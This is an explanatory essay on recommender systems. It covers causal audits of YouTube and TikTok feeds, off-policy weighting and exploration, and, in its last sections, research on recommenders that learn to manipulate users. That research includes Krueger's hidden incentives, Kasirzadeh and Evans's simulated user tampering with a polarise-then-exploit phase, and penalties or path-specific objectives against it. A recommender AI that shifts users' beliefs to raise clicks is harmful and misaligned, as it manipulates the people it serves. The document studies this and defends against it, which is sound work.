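A click on a recommendation doesn't prove that the recommendation caused the visit. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of an Amazon shopper who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. Estimates that attribute 10–30% of a shop's activity to recommenders include such clicks, even though the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. The same problem applies to the argument that recommendations lead people step by step down "rabbit holes" to more extreme material, since they might have looked for that material anyway.

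That argument has mostly been about YouTube. As *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) recounts, Zeynep Tufekci proposed in 2018 that YouTube recommended increasingly extreme videos to hold people's attention. Ledwich and Zaitsev found in 2019 that the algorithm favoured mainstream media, but a large audit in 2020 found recommendation paths that led to extremist content.

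Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, separated the algorithm's effect from that of the user's choices more convincingly. They used the viewing histories of 125 people from a panel of American desktop users, 93 of whom watched far-right videos. Four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the person had watched, while the others followed the recommendations by fixed rules, such as always taking the top video in the sidebar.

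On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the person's viewing. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In another test, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

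These results are strong evidence that YouTube's recommendations did not, by themselves, pull people further to the right in early 2023. But recommendations may have helped form a person's taste before the experiment began, and the design treats that taste as the person's own. A real viewer may also pick the most extreme of fifteen suggestions, which an account choosing at random would seldom do. Because YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce viewing of borderline content, we can't use these results to judge whether the earlier accusations were true.

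### How quickly a TikTok feed narrows

TikTok's For You feed narrows within a few hundred videos if an account responds to only one subject. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), researchers had each account search for a topic, watch 25 videos about it, and then go through 200 videos in the feed, watching only those on the topic. Cooking videos made up 44.5% of the feed for the cooking accounts, and sports betting videos made up the same share for the betting accounts. For an account that skipped everything, the figures were 8.5% and 1.5%, so the betting accounts saw about thirty times as many betting videos.

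*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 68 accounts, each run for an hour a day over 9 to 15 days. A language model judged whether each video matched an account's assigned interest and opinion. The accounts watched, liked and saved matching videos and skipped the rest, except that most also watched any cooking videos that came up. When accounts began with equal interest in cooking and a divisive topic, about 70% of their feed soon matched their interests, but nearly all of the matching videos were about cooking.

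Other accounts began with a divisive topic alone. The eight accounts assigned to American politics saw 5,117 political videos, and politics kept its share of their feeds throughout. Groups of eight accounts assigned to other topics saw 735 videos about the flat earth, 126 about vaccines and only 6 about climate change, and cooking gradually took over their feeds. The researchers see signs that TikTok suppresses topics prone to misinformation, noting that hashtags about vaccines are about as common as those about politics. But hashtag counts don't measure how well videos hold people's attention, so viewers' habits could still explain part of the difference.

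Accounts that favoured one political side mostly saw videos from that side, and the balance stayed steady. Accounts that watched both sides equally saw mostly left-leaning political videos, whose share rose from about 85% to 90%. Pecher and colleagues caution that American events in January 2026, when these accounts ran, may have influenced this.

An account that watches everything on one subject and skips nearly everything else will get a narrow feed from any recommender that responds to behaviour. The audits therefore show how fast TikTok responds, but not how narrow most people's feeds are. *PersonaAct* (2026) used simulated users with more varied habits on three Chinese video apps and still found that the variety of videos fell as they watched. Some simulated users could leave their established topics more easily than others, and this also varied by app. On Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart,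 one simulated user scored 0.29 on this measure and another scored 0.11.

The exact percentages also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated audits from several years earlier and found that watching a video had the strongest effect on later recommendations, whereas an earlier study had found that following an account did. Measuring personalisation differently could also reverse a finding. TikTok's records of the automated accounts used for auditing suggested that it sometimes ignored their likes and follows, so some of the earlier comparisons may have measured how TikTok treats bots.

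### Why the models run away and the audits mostly don't

Models of this feedback usually assume that the recommender has more control over what users watch than it really does. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2022) proves that a feed will end up with a single category if it recommends only the categories in a user's recent history and the user watches nothing else. Suppose the feed looks at the last three videos. Once all three are about football, it will recommend only football from then on. But if the user finds one video in ten through search or a friend, and half of those are about music, each new video has at least a 5% chance of bringing music back. The feed may still be mostly football, but it can't stay limited to football forever.

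People also turn down recommendations. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023), Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West simulated a recommender with political videos from far left to far right. When users who had started with a far-right video chose at random from their recommendations, the far-right share of those recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in twenty steps. When users chose according to their tastes, they watched less extreme content on average than if they had chosen from the whole catalogue without a recommender. Few users wanted extreme content, so the system did little to promote it. The same would happen with harmless niche subjects such as Japanese carpentry. The researchers present this as a possible explanation of the conflicting evidence on amplification, not as a realistic model of YouTube.

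Live platforms also constantly add new items and demote some kinds of content, and most of the models leave out both. The theorems describe what happens eventually, while the audits last days or weeks.

The audits can detect popularity bias or a narrowing feed, but they can't detect the changes in taste that Jiang, Kalimeris and their colleagues model, because the automated accounts follow fixed instructions and have no tastes to change. A stable feed in an audit is therefore no evidence against those changes.

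*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site built to resemble YouTube. The researchers altered the recommendations to create filter bubbles and rabbit holes, and found little effect on political opinions. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. This is good evidence against a strong immediate effect, but it can't rule out a small drift that builds up over months. In the example from Jiang and colleagues' model, 100 showings raised the chance of a click from 73% to 83%. Twenty showings would raise it only to 75%, a change that an experiment could easily miss.

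## Correcting biased data by weighting and exploration

Researchers can still estimate from a skewed log how a neglected item would have done, as long as the system sometimes showed it. The standard method, inverse propensity weighting, divides each logged reward by the probability (the propensity) that the system would show that item in that situation, so a click on a rarely shown item counts for more.

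Suppose a system chooses at random between two items, giving A 90% of showings and B 10%. Out of 1,000 showings, A gets 900 with 90 clicks and B gets 100 with 20 clicks. To estimate the click rate if the system always showed B, divide B's clicks by 0.1 and average over all 1,000 showings:

(20 / 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.20

For always showing A, the estimate is (90 / 0.9) / 1,000 = 0.10, so B does twice as well.

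Dividing B's 20 clicks by its 100 showings would have given the same answer, but only because this system's choice of what to show didn't depend on the user. Suppose instead that 1,000 fans of a band and 1,000 other people open an app. The system shows a concert clip to half the fans, of whom 30% click, and to 5% of the others, of whom 4% click. The raw click rate is 152 out of 550, or 28%. Weighting gives (150 / 0.5 + 2 / 0.05) / 2,000 = 17%, the rate the clip would get if everyone saw it.

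### Rare items and missing ones

The estimate gets noisier as B gets rarer. The following figures assume that B's true click rate is 0.20 and that the log holds 1,000 showings.

| Chance of showing B | Expected showings of B | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | ±0.04 |
| 1% | 10 | ±0.14 |
| 0.1% | 1 | ±0.45 |
| 0 | 0 | No usable estimate |

In the third row, if B appears once, its estimated click rate is 100% with a click and 0% without one. In the last row, the formula returns zero however good B is. Rawat (2026) notes more generally in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that no reweighting can recover an outcome nobody observed.

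Weighted estimates are much noisier for sequences of recommendations because the weights of the individual recommendations multiply. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten recommendations in a session, that session gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A few such sessions can largely determine the estimate.

Engineers often cap the weights, which reduces the noise but undercounts the rare items that most needed the correction. The doubly robust estimate instead starts from a model's prediction for every showing and uses the weighted log only to correct the model's mistakes. If the model predicts a 15% click rate for B, B's 100 showings should produce 15 clicks. They produced 20, so the correction is (5 / 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.05, and adding it to the predicted 0.15 again gives an estimate of 0.20. The method works, at least roughly, if either the model or the probabilities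 are accurate, as Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*. The gain in precision can be modest. Here the typical error falls only from 0.044 to 0.040, because even a good model can't predict which individual showings will end in a click.

*Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) subtracts a single constant from the rewards before weighting them and derives the value that leaves the least noise. In simulations, this gave lower errors than the usual doubly robust estimate.

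All these methods need the probabilities of the recommender's decisions, and a recommender that always shows its top-scoring items doesn't have useful ones. Facebook's Horizon, a reinforcement learning platform that Rawat describes, was used to train a policy that decided whether to send people notifications. Horizon saves the probability of each decision at the time of the decision. Where no such record exists, engineers can train a second model to imitate the old system and use that model's probabilities instead, but any errors in the imitation carry over into the weights.

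### YouTube's correction

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known live test of weighting, which YouTube ran on one of the models that nominate videos for its home page and sidebar. The model learned by reinforcement learning from choices that earlier and parallel recommenders had made. This is called off-policy learning because policies other than the one being trained produced the data. Each example's weight was the new policy's probability of choosing the video divided by the old policies' estimated probability of choosing it.

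In a small simulation, ten items are worth 1 to 10 points, and the old policy shows the worst one most often. Without the weights, the learner ends up choosing each item in proportion to its value times its past exposure, so it chooses the best item 4.5% of the time, the same as the worst. With the weights, it settles on the best item.

On YouTube, the correction nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the most-nominated videos. A separate ranking model then chose among the nominations, so what viewers saw may have changed less.

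The researchers also developed a "top-K" version for pages that show several videos at once. The basic correction keeps raising the probability of the single best video towards 100%. The top-K version multiplies each training step by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where π is the video's current probability and K is the number of videos drawn. When K is 16, the multiplier is 15.8 for a video with a probability of 0.1% and 0.08 for one at 30%. Training therefore nearly stops raising a video's probability once the video is almost certain to appear, so other videos can become more likely to be shown.

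| Change tested | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on exploratory data from 5% of users | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Basic off-policy correction | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K version in place of the basic one | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Raising the cap on weights from about 20 to about 148 | −0.52% | Not reported |

Each change had a different baseline, so the gains can't be added together. The last row shows that noisy weights can do damage on a live platform. Chen and colleagues took the increase in videos viewed under the basic correction as a sign that people enjoyed themselves more, but slightly more videos in about the same time could equally mean that people gave up on them sooner. Weighting corrects the data but doesn't change the reward, so if watch time is a poor measure of what viewers value, the corrected system will still optimize for it, and more effectively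 than before.

Public evidence on what platforms do now is patchy. Matveev and colleagues, who work mostly at the Russian company AI VK, write that two recent generative systems, OneRec and JD.com's OxygenREC, train on their own output and in effect learn to match a reward model's scores. This training doesn't need weights to correct for an old policy's choices. But the reward model has usually learned from logged responses, so it can reintroduce exposure bias, as happened with the overrated phone charger. JD.com's later version, which rewards recorded clicks and purchases directly, still learns only from products that shoppers had a chance to see.

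Matveev and colleagues apply weighting to a music recommender. YouTube's method kept only the weight for the current choice, but theirs also keeps some of the weights for later choices in the session. This raised the estimated reward per session on a public log of listening, with no live test. Both training and evaluation depend on estimated probabilities, so errors in them could make the new policy look better than it is.

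### What exploration costs users

Exploration can fill gaps in the log that weighting can't. The simplest kind shows a random item on a small share of showings. In a large catalogue this loses many clicks, because most items suit any given person badly. If the system's own choices get clicks 10% of the time and random ones 1%, exploring on 5% of showings reduces total clicks by 4.5%. Random exploration also gathers data slowly, since a million random showings across ten million videos average 0.1 per video.

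Chen and colleagues ruled out purely random exploration at YouTube because it would probably produce inappropriate recommendations. Instead, their system kept some of the most probable videos and drew the rest at random from a longer list of good candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. For example, if three candidates score 2, 1 and 0, and the chance of each is proportional to e raised to its score, the chances are 67%, 24% and 9%. Serving recommendations this way caused no significant change in watch time. However, a video outside the list still has no chance of being recommended, so the system learns nothing about it.

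A more selective method explores where the model is least certain. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested such a method on a very large short-video platform. The ranking model summarises each pairing of a viewer and a video as 128 numbers, and the system keeps a running record of the combinations of numbers seen in training. The less a new pairing resembles those already recorded, the wider its range of plausible scores. In the simplest case, where football and cooking clips have nothing in common, training on 10,000 football examples and 4 cooking examples makes the range for cooking 50 times as wide as the range for football (the square root of 10,000/4). The system then applies Thompson sampling to these ranges.

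In a six-week live test, positive interactions with videos less than an hour old rose by 1.49%, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics. The number of "satisfied" daily users also grew, although the platform surveyed only some users and predicted satisfaction from their answers.

The same team ran an experiment that reserved slots for new and rarely seen videos. Because the two groups in an ordinary A/B test share one catalogue, the researchers divided the videos as well as the users between the groups. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it lost its reserved slots and had to compete normally. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed each of the higher thresholds, from 10,000 to 10 million positive interactions, in the exploration group than in the control group. This suggests that the ordinary system would have missed some videos with wide appeal.

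Su and colleagues tested whether viewers gain from a larger supply of successful videos by hiding a random part of the catalogue from each viewer for four weeks. The number of satisfied users fell, and the loss grew over time. This supports their case only indirectly, because hiding videos at random removes some that people already love, which may hurt more than adding unfamiliar ones helps.

Exploration doesn't always cause a measurable loss. In a four-week test on Facebook Watch, the company's video section, *PIE* (2023) found that exploration led to more strong connections between viewers and creators, with no significant change in viewing or retention. In Meta's advertising business, however, Rawat reports that randomly varying automated bids by about 5% for two weeks reduced performance by roughly half a percent on the traffic involved. These results are averages, so they don't show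 whether most of the loss fell on a few people.

### When exploration is unsafe

Exploration can expose people to items that do harm even when shown once, whereas a dull video only wastes a few seconds. Suppose an app gives 10,000 new uploads 100 trial showings each, and 1% of the uploads are harmful. People then see harmful videos 10,000 times. Screening that catches 90% of the harmful uploads before the trial cuts this to 1,000, not counting later showings of any that do well in the trial and reach a larger audience.

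Choosing items by uncertainty may raise this risk. The system in Su and colleagues' test was most uncertain about new and unpopular videos, which the fewest people have had a chance to report. Uncertainty about a person can also be a problem. If an account hasn't been shown casino clips for months, the system has little recent evidence of how the user responds to them and may try one again. That could be a serious mistake if the user has stopped gambling.

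A platform can reduce these risks by screening items before it explores them, limiting early showings, and excluding some products and users. Each exclusion leaves data missing from the log, and weighting can't make up for it. Excluding a possibly dangerous charger is still justified, because the shop can have it tested in a laboratory, which will reveal more about the risk of fire than clicks and purchases would.

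Even safe items can produce unwelcome results, since exploration finds whatever raises the reward. The sleep-reminder campaign may be an example.

### One reminder to go to bed

The short-video platform in Luo and colleagues' study has over 400 million daily users in China. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded the reminders. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform boosted these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the clips entered their feed. The researchers analysed 100,000 users from the boosted group and 100,000 from the rest.

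The increase in the treated group's use faded gradually after the campaign. Late-night use was 14.75% higher during the campaign, 6.9% higher a week after it, and 3.6% higher after eight weeks. Total use was 2.18% higher during the campaign and stayed nearly 1% higher for the next six weeks, after which the difference was no longer significant.

The usual checks support the experiment. Treated users who never opened the app in the small hours that week saw hardly any more reminders than similar control users, and used the app no more. Time spent on live streams, which the boosted feed doesn't rank, didn't change. The late-night effect is far too large to come from chance differences from random assignment.

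Most of the treated group, however, never saw a reminder. One appeared in the feeds of 18.48% of treated users and 2.26% of controls, who came across it through the normal ranking. The campaign therefore changed exposure for 16.22% of people. If it affected only them, the averages imply

late-night use: 14.75% / 0.1622 ≈ 91%
total use: 2.18% / 0.1622 ≈ 13%

Luo and colleagues' own estimates are almost the same, at 92.85% and 13.51%. If the people in the sample used the app for the platform's average of about 1.8 hours a day, each person reached by the boost used it for around 15 extra minutes a day. The figures average over the days before the person saw the clip, so the increase afterwards must have been larger.

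The 93% figure compares these people's increase in late-night use with the average for everyone, including the third of the sample who never used the app at those hours, so it doesn't mean that they nearly doubled their own use. Leaving out that third raises the average by half and lowers the percentage to about 61%. People who saw a reminder were probably up later and more often than other night-time users, which would lower it further. The number of extra minutes is the same with any baseline.

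### Did the system learn from the clip?

Luo and colleagues use a model to explain how a short campaign could correct a low estimate of someone's interest in celebrity videos. In the model, the system changes its recommendations only when new evidence moves its estimate by more than a threshold. Suppose the system estimates the person's interest at 0.2, the true value is 0.6, and the threshold is 0.1. A few stray celebrity clips move the estimate a tenth of the way to the true value, to 0.24, and the recommendations stay the same. If responses to the campaign move it halfway, to 0.4, the system starts to recommend more celebrity videos. The campaign can then end without reversing that change.

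The contents of people's feeds offer some support for this. Celebrity videos' share of recommendations rose by 1.46% in relative terms during the campaign, from 2.03% to about 2.06%. Across 38 categories, share grew most for those that celebrity fans had tended to see before the experiment.

But games gained more than celebrity videos. The share of games rose by 3.85% during the campaign and stayed 3.89% higher over the next eight weeks, while the gain for celebrity videos shrank to 0.58%. This is odd if the system had mainly detected a taste for celebrities. The platform's scores also take the time of day into account. If treated users were awake later for some other reason, their feeds might have filled with whatever the system usually shows at 3 a.m., so the late nights could have caused the change in content rather than resulted from it.

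People watched a larger share of their recommended videos in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, the increase should have been mainly in related videos. The researchers accept that a stronger attachment to the platform could also explain the increase, but point out that live streams didn't benefit.

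Their remaining test divided users by how many celebrity videos they had been getting. The share of such videos should have risen most for users in the middle, about whom the system had some evidence but not enough. It rose by 1.13% and 1.71% in two of the middle groups. It rose by 0.62% for users who had been getting the fewest and did not rise for those who had been getting the most. These differences fit the theory but aren't statistically significant, so they add little support for it.

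It is hard to see how one clip could have this effect. Luo and colleagues stress that the boost affected at most one in 400 of a day's recommendations. Over the eight-day campaign, the share was closer to one in 3,200, and people watched about 120 other videos a day that also gave the system information about their tastes. Learning shared across users doesn't explain the effect, because anything the model learned about viewers in general from the treated group would also have changed the control group's feeds and narrowed the gap between the groups. The difference has to come from what the system learned about each treated person, or from what that person did next.

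A single clip could retrain people's feeds by leading them to other content. Someone might watch the reminder, look up the celebrity, follow them and watch ten more clips, giving the system much more to learn from than the original view alone. The study doesn't track whether individual people did this, so the explanation is only plausible. A platform could test it by showing the reminder to two random groups and training the system on only one group's responses to the reminder and to anything they watched because of it.

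## When changing the user raises the reward

A recommender can raise its reward by learning what a person likes or by changing what they like. A preference shift is a change in taste or belief caused by recommendations, and it can happen without anyone planning it. Commercial recommenders target behaviour such as clicks and purchases, and *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes how behaviour and preferences can change each other in a runaway feedback loop.

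Suppose a user clicks on 40% of left-wing items and 10% of right-wing ones. Seeing one right-wing item irritates the user and permanently raises the click rate on left-wing items to 50%. Showing it costs 0.3 expected clicks now (0.4 − 0.1) and gains 0.1 at each later step. If n steps remain afterwards, the expected clicks are

left-wing items throughout: 0.4 + 0.4n
one right-wing item first: 0.1 + 0.5n

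Showing the right-wing item increases total clicks when more than three steps remain. Over a session of ten items, it raises the total from 4.0 clicks to 4.6.

The designers specified only clicks as the reward. A reinforcement learning system tries different sequences of recommendations and keeps those that produce the most clicks, which requires no concept of politics or irritation. A myopic system compares only the immediate rewards, 0.4 and 0.1, so it never deliberately shows the right-wing item. With a discount γ and no fixed end, the extra later clicks are worth 0.1γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds the immediate loss of 0.3 once γ is above 0.75.

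Real effects are probably much smaller. If one right-wing item raised the click rate only from 40% to 40.1%, showing it would still increase total clicks from anyone who went on to see more than 300 items, provided the effect lasted. But an experiment would need millions of people in each group to detect the increase, as with small changes in return visits, and most shops have too few users for that, though a large platform has enough.

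The example also assumes that opposing views harden people's opinions. If people instead come to like whatever they see, as in some models of interest drift, showing left-wing items would itself raise later clicks. A myopic system would then shift the user's preferences without giving up any clicks.

### How training can reveal a hidden incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change the data they will later receive, which it calls auto-induced distributional shift. This shift can be welcome, as when a good collision warning changes how people drive. A recommender can cause it by changing people's interests or by changing who uses the service. Suppose a system correctly predicts 90% of clicks by 100 sports fans and 50% by 100 people with broader tastes, so its overall accuracy is 70%. If poor recommendations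 drive away half of the second group, overall accuracy rises to 77%, although the predictions are no better for either group.

The researchers say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the measured result. It is hidden if the learner acts as though it were absent, and revealed if training tends to lead the learner to that behaviour. Making a system myopic is one way to hide the incentive to change users. The researchers wanted to know whether it would stay hidden if engineers changed the training method but not the reward.

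They tested this with a small game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to "cooperate" or "defect". Cooperating subtracts half a point now and adds one point at the next step. A learner that counts only immediate reward should therefore defect, and defecting counts as passing the test. Cooperating is like the right-wing item in that both bring a loss now and a larger gain later.

Ordinary myopic learners almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this change, learners often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent comparisons. Each learner still counted only immediate reward, but having happened to cooperate earlier could raise its score by the time of the comparison, making the procedure more likely to copy it.

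Even without selection, a myopic learner trained with Q-learning mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs when the researchers gave it a particular starting point. Because it tended to repeat its last action, it often cooperated just as the reward for earlier cooperation arrived, which made cooperating look better than it was.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. They assumed that people would grow more interested in the topics they saw and use the service more when they liked those topics. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed people's interests and the mix of users faster. It increased these changes only in systems with an accuracy above 60%, and reduced them in less accurate systems.

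Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner that changes one group of users leaves the benefit to the next learner. This worked in the small games, where cooperation fell close to its original level in most settings. In the news simulation, it did not significantly change the speed or extent of the shift under population-based training. The researchers think the copies had drifted so far apart that what worked in one no longer suited the next. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt reran the simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They found that context swapping slowed the drift in preferences at first, because it slowed learning, but eventually increased it by making the recommender more accurate.

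A company does something similar to population-based training when it tests several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement. Even if every version is myopic, one that happens to make its users easier to please will have an advantage by the fourth week. Krueger and colleagues did not test this, and a month may be too short for the effect to matter.

### A causal diagram of the user

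*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to identify which parts of an AI system's surroundings it could have an incentive to observe or control. A causal influence diagram shows the system's decisions, its rewards and everything that connects them, with arrows from causes to effects.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, drew such a diagram for a media recommender. The simplest version has one path:

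recommendation → recorded behaviour → reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this leaves out the user's opinions. In their example, Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob recognised friends in the photographs. The system has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for each user's opinions and interests, which affects clicks and which recommendations can change. This creates another path:

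recommendation → user's opinions → later behaviour → later reward

The system's decisions can affect users' opinions, which in turn affect its reward. The researchers call this an instrumental control incentive. This incentive favors changing users' opinions only if some change the system can cause would increase the reward.

User tampering is "learnable", by their definition, if the system can affect the user's opinions and has an incentive to do so. A system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. In the example with left-wing and right-wing items, training in that world would produce a system that shows only left-wing items. The real system exploits user tampering because it shows a right-wing item first.

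This definition does not require harm, and it covers some behaviour that most people would welcome. For example, a system might avoid clickbait because people who feel misled lose trust and click less later. If their trust could not fall, the same training would have taught the system to use clickbait. So if trust counts as a belief, avoiding clickbait counts as "exploiting user tampering" under this definition.

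Kasirzadeh and Evans also distinguish user tampering from reward tampering, in which a system interferes with how its reward is calculated, for example by making every click count twice. In user tampering, the calculation stays the same, but the system changes the user so that they click twice as often, for instance.

The distinction matters because several remedies for reward tampering do not work for recommenders. They assume that the hidden quantity open to tampering does not directly affect what the system observes next. A recommender cannot meet this condition, since clicks are useful only because they depend on the user's interests. In principle, engineers could instead build a model of the user's preferences, freeze it, and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts. But a user who later became interested in politics without the recommender's influence would keep getting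 recommendations for their former interests.

### Three phases in a simulation

To see whether a system would learn to tamper, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender with three news sources and five types of user.

| User | Clicks on left-wing items | Centrist items | Right-wing items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
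| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The system made 30 recommendations to one user at a time. It had data on how many items it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked, but not on the user's type. It used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each choice in each situation and revises the estimate after every step.

For left-leaning users, the system learned a strategy with three phases. During roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing and centrist items, and the responses revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing items, even though these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing items, which the users now clicked on more often. For right-leaning users, the strategy was the same with left and right swapped. The same phases appeared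 with four new types of user that were not included in training.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising response into their simulated users. Each time a left-wing user saw a right-wing item, a rule multiplied that user's click rate on left-wing items by a random factor that averaged above 1, and the reverse applied to right-wing users. They based the rule on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, but they stress that it is a great simplification. The experiment shows that a standard algorithm can discover and use such a response without prior information that it exists, but it provides no evidence that people respond this way.

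If that factor is always 1.25 and the system has already correctly identified the user as strong-left, the expected clicks over 30 recommendations, with the researchers' 75% cap on click rates, are as follows.

| Right-wing items shown first | Later click rate on left-wing items | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 12.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 14.60 |
| 2 | 62.5% | 17.70 |
| 3 | 75% | 20.55 |
| 4 | 75% | 19.90 |

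The polarising phase ends because a fourth right-wing item reduces clicks and can no longer raise the rate. The phase would last longer if the factor were weaker.

The centrist user was an exception, as the system mostly showed them centrist items. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a sign that the system had learned it could not influence centrists. The rule applied only to left-wing and right-wing users, so the system had no centrist response to exploit. This makes the centrist a useful control, because the system polarised only the users whose polarisation could raise its reward.

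The reward comparison is less informative. A simple alternative policy recommended the first ten items at random, then chose whichever source had earned the most clicks per item. It collected about as many clicks as the learned policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the system learned to tamper with users when another policy was nearly as good. But ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side, so the alternative also polarised its users, though accidentally. To measure how many extra clicks tampering earned, the researchers would have needed to compare the learned policy with one that didn't polarise anyone.

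They chose ordinary Q-learning because, given enough training, it provably converges on the best policy in a problem this small. Commercial systems use neural networks, which offer no such guarantee, and handle millions of items and noisier data, so they may never find a strategy of this kind even where one exists.

### Penalising preference shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes forecasting how a new recommender would change users' preferences before it goes live. A model trained on past recommendations and choices estimates a user's current preferences and predicts their next choice. By adding each predicted choice to the user's history and repeating the process, the model can simulate how preferences would develop under the new recommender.

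A forecast alone is not enough to judge which changes are acceptable. The researchers use two reference points that they consider fairly safe: the user's starting preferences, and the preferences the user would develop with random recommendations, which they call natural shifts. They then reward the system for choosing items that score well under both of these and under the user's current preferences.

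Suppose a user initially rates cookery clips 0.8 and gambling clips 0.2. A feed full of gambling clips would raise the gambling rating to 0.9, while random recommendations would change the ratings to 0.7 for cookery and 0.3 for gambling. A system that counts only current preferences earns more by shifting the user towards gambling clips (0.9) than by showing cookery clips to the unchanged user (0.8). The penalised reward also adds the clip's rating under the user's initial preferences and under the preferences that random recommendations would produce, so a gambling clip earns 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4 and a cookery clip earns 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.3.

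The researchers tested the method on simulated users.

| System | Engagement | Score under starting preferences | Score under natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning got the most engagement by shifting users to preferences that made their behavior more predictable. Their eventual choices had no value to them by the standard of their starting preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but cut engagement by 30%. The paper describes this loss as slight, but it would probably be significant to a company that earns its money from engagement.

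The researchers trained these systems directly on the simulated users. A company would have to rely on a learned model of its users, which can make a harmful system look safer than it is. For the unpenalised reinforcement learning system, the most manipulative one, the learned model estimated a total of 8.91 when the true total was 6.33, though it still ranked the penalised system higher. When the researchers trained a penalised system entirely inside the learned model, its true total was 15.52, almost as good as with direct training.

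Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that changing the user would raise the reward, and they acknowledge that this may not hold on every real platform. They also have to assume how people choose among the items they see, because nobody can observe preferences directly.

Random recommendations are a questionable standard for which changes in a user's preferences are natural. A person who comes to love opera through well-chosen recordings would not have done so with a random feed, so the penalty counts against the system that introduced them to it.

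### Ignoring the path through the user

Farquhar and colleagues remove the incentive to change people instead of penalising the change. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by manipulating it. Political beliefs are an example. Their path-specific objective rewards an action only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part.

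In the example with left-wing and right-wing items, the system would estimate the value of showing a right-wing item as though the click rate on left-wing items stayed at 40%. By that estimate, showing the item would still lose 0.3 clicks but gain none, so the system would have no incentive to show it.

The researchers illustrate the idea with a robot fetching an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short route, and an ordinary learner pushes the person into a river and collects a reward of 10. With a path-specific objective, the robot takes the long route for a reward of 1, but it uses the short route if the person falls in by accident. Similarly, a recommender could respond when a user becomes interested in politics for reasons of their own, which a permanently frozen model of the user could not do.

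Removing a recommender's incentive to change users' preferences does not stop it from changing them. When Farquhar and colleagues applied three versions of their objective to Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, preferences still drifted, but more slowly. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even a random recommender caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it showed the same topics more often. The three versions barely reduced accuracy and increased training time by less than 15%.

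The objective therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already encounter influences from many directions. But they add that if the content that best fits a person's present views also radicalises them, the system will radicalise them as a side effect of providing interesting content.

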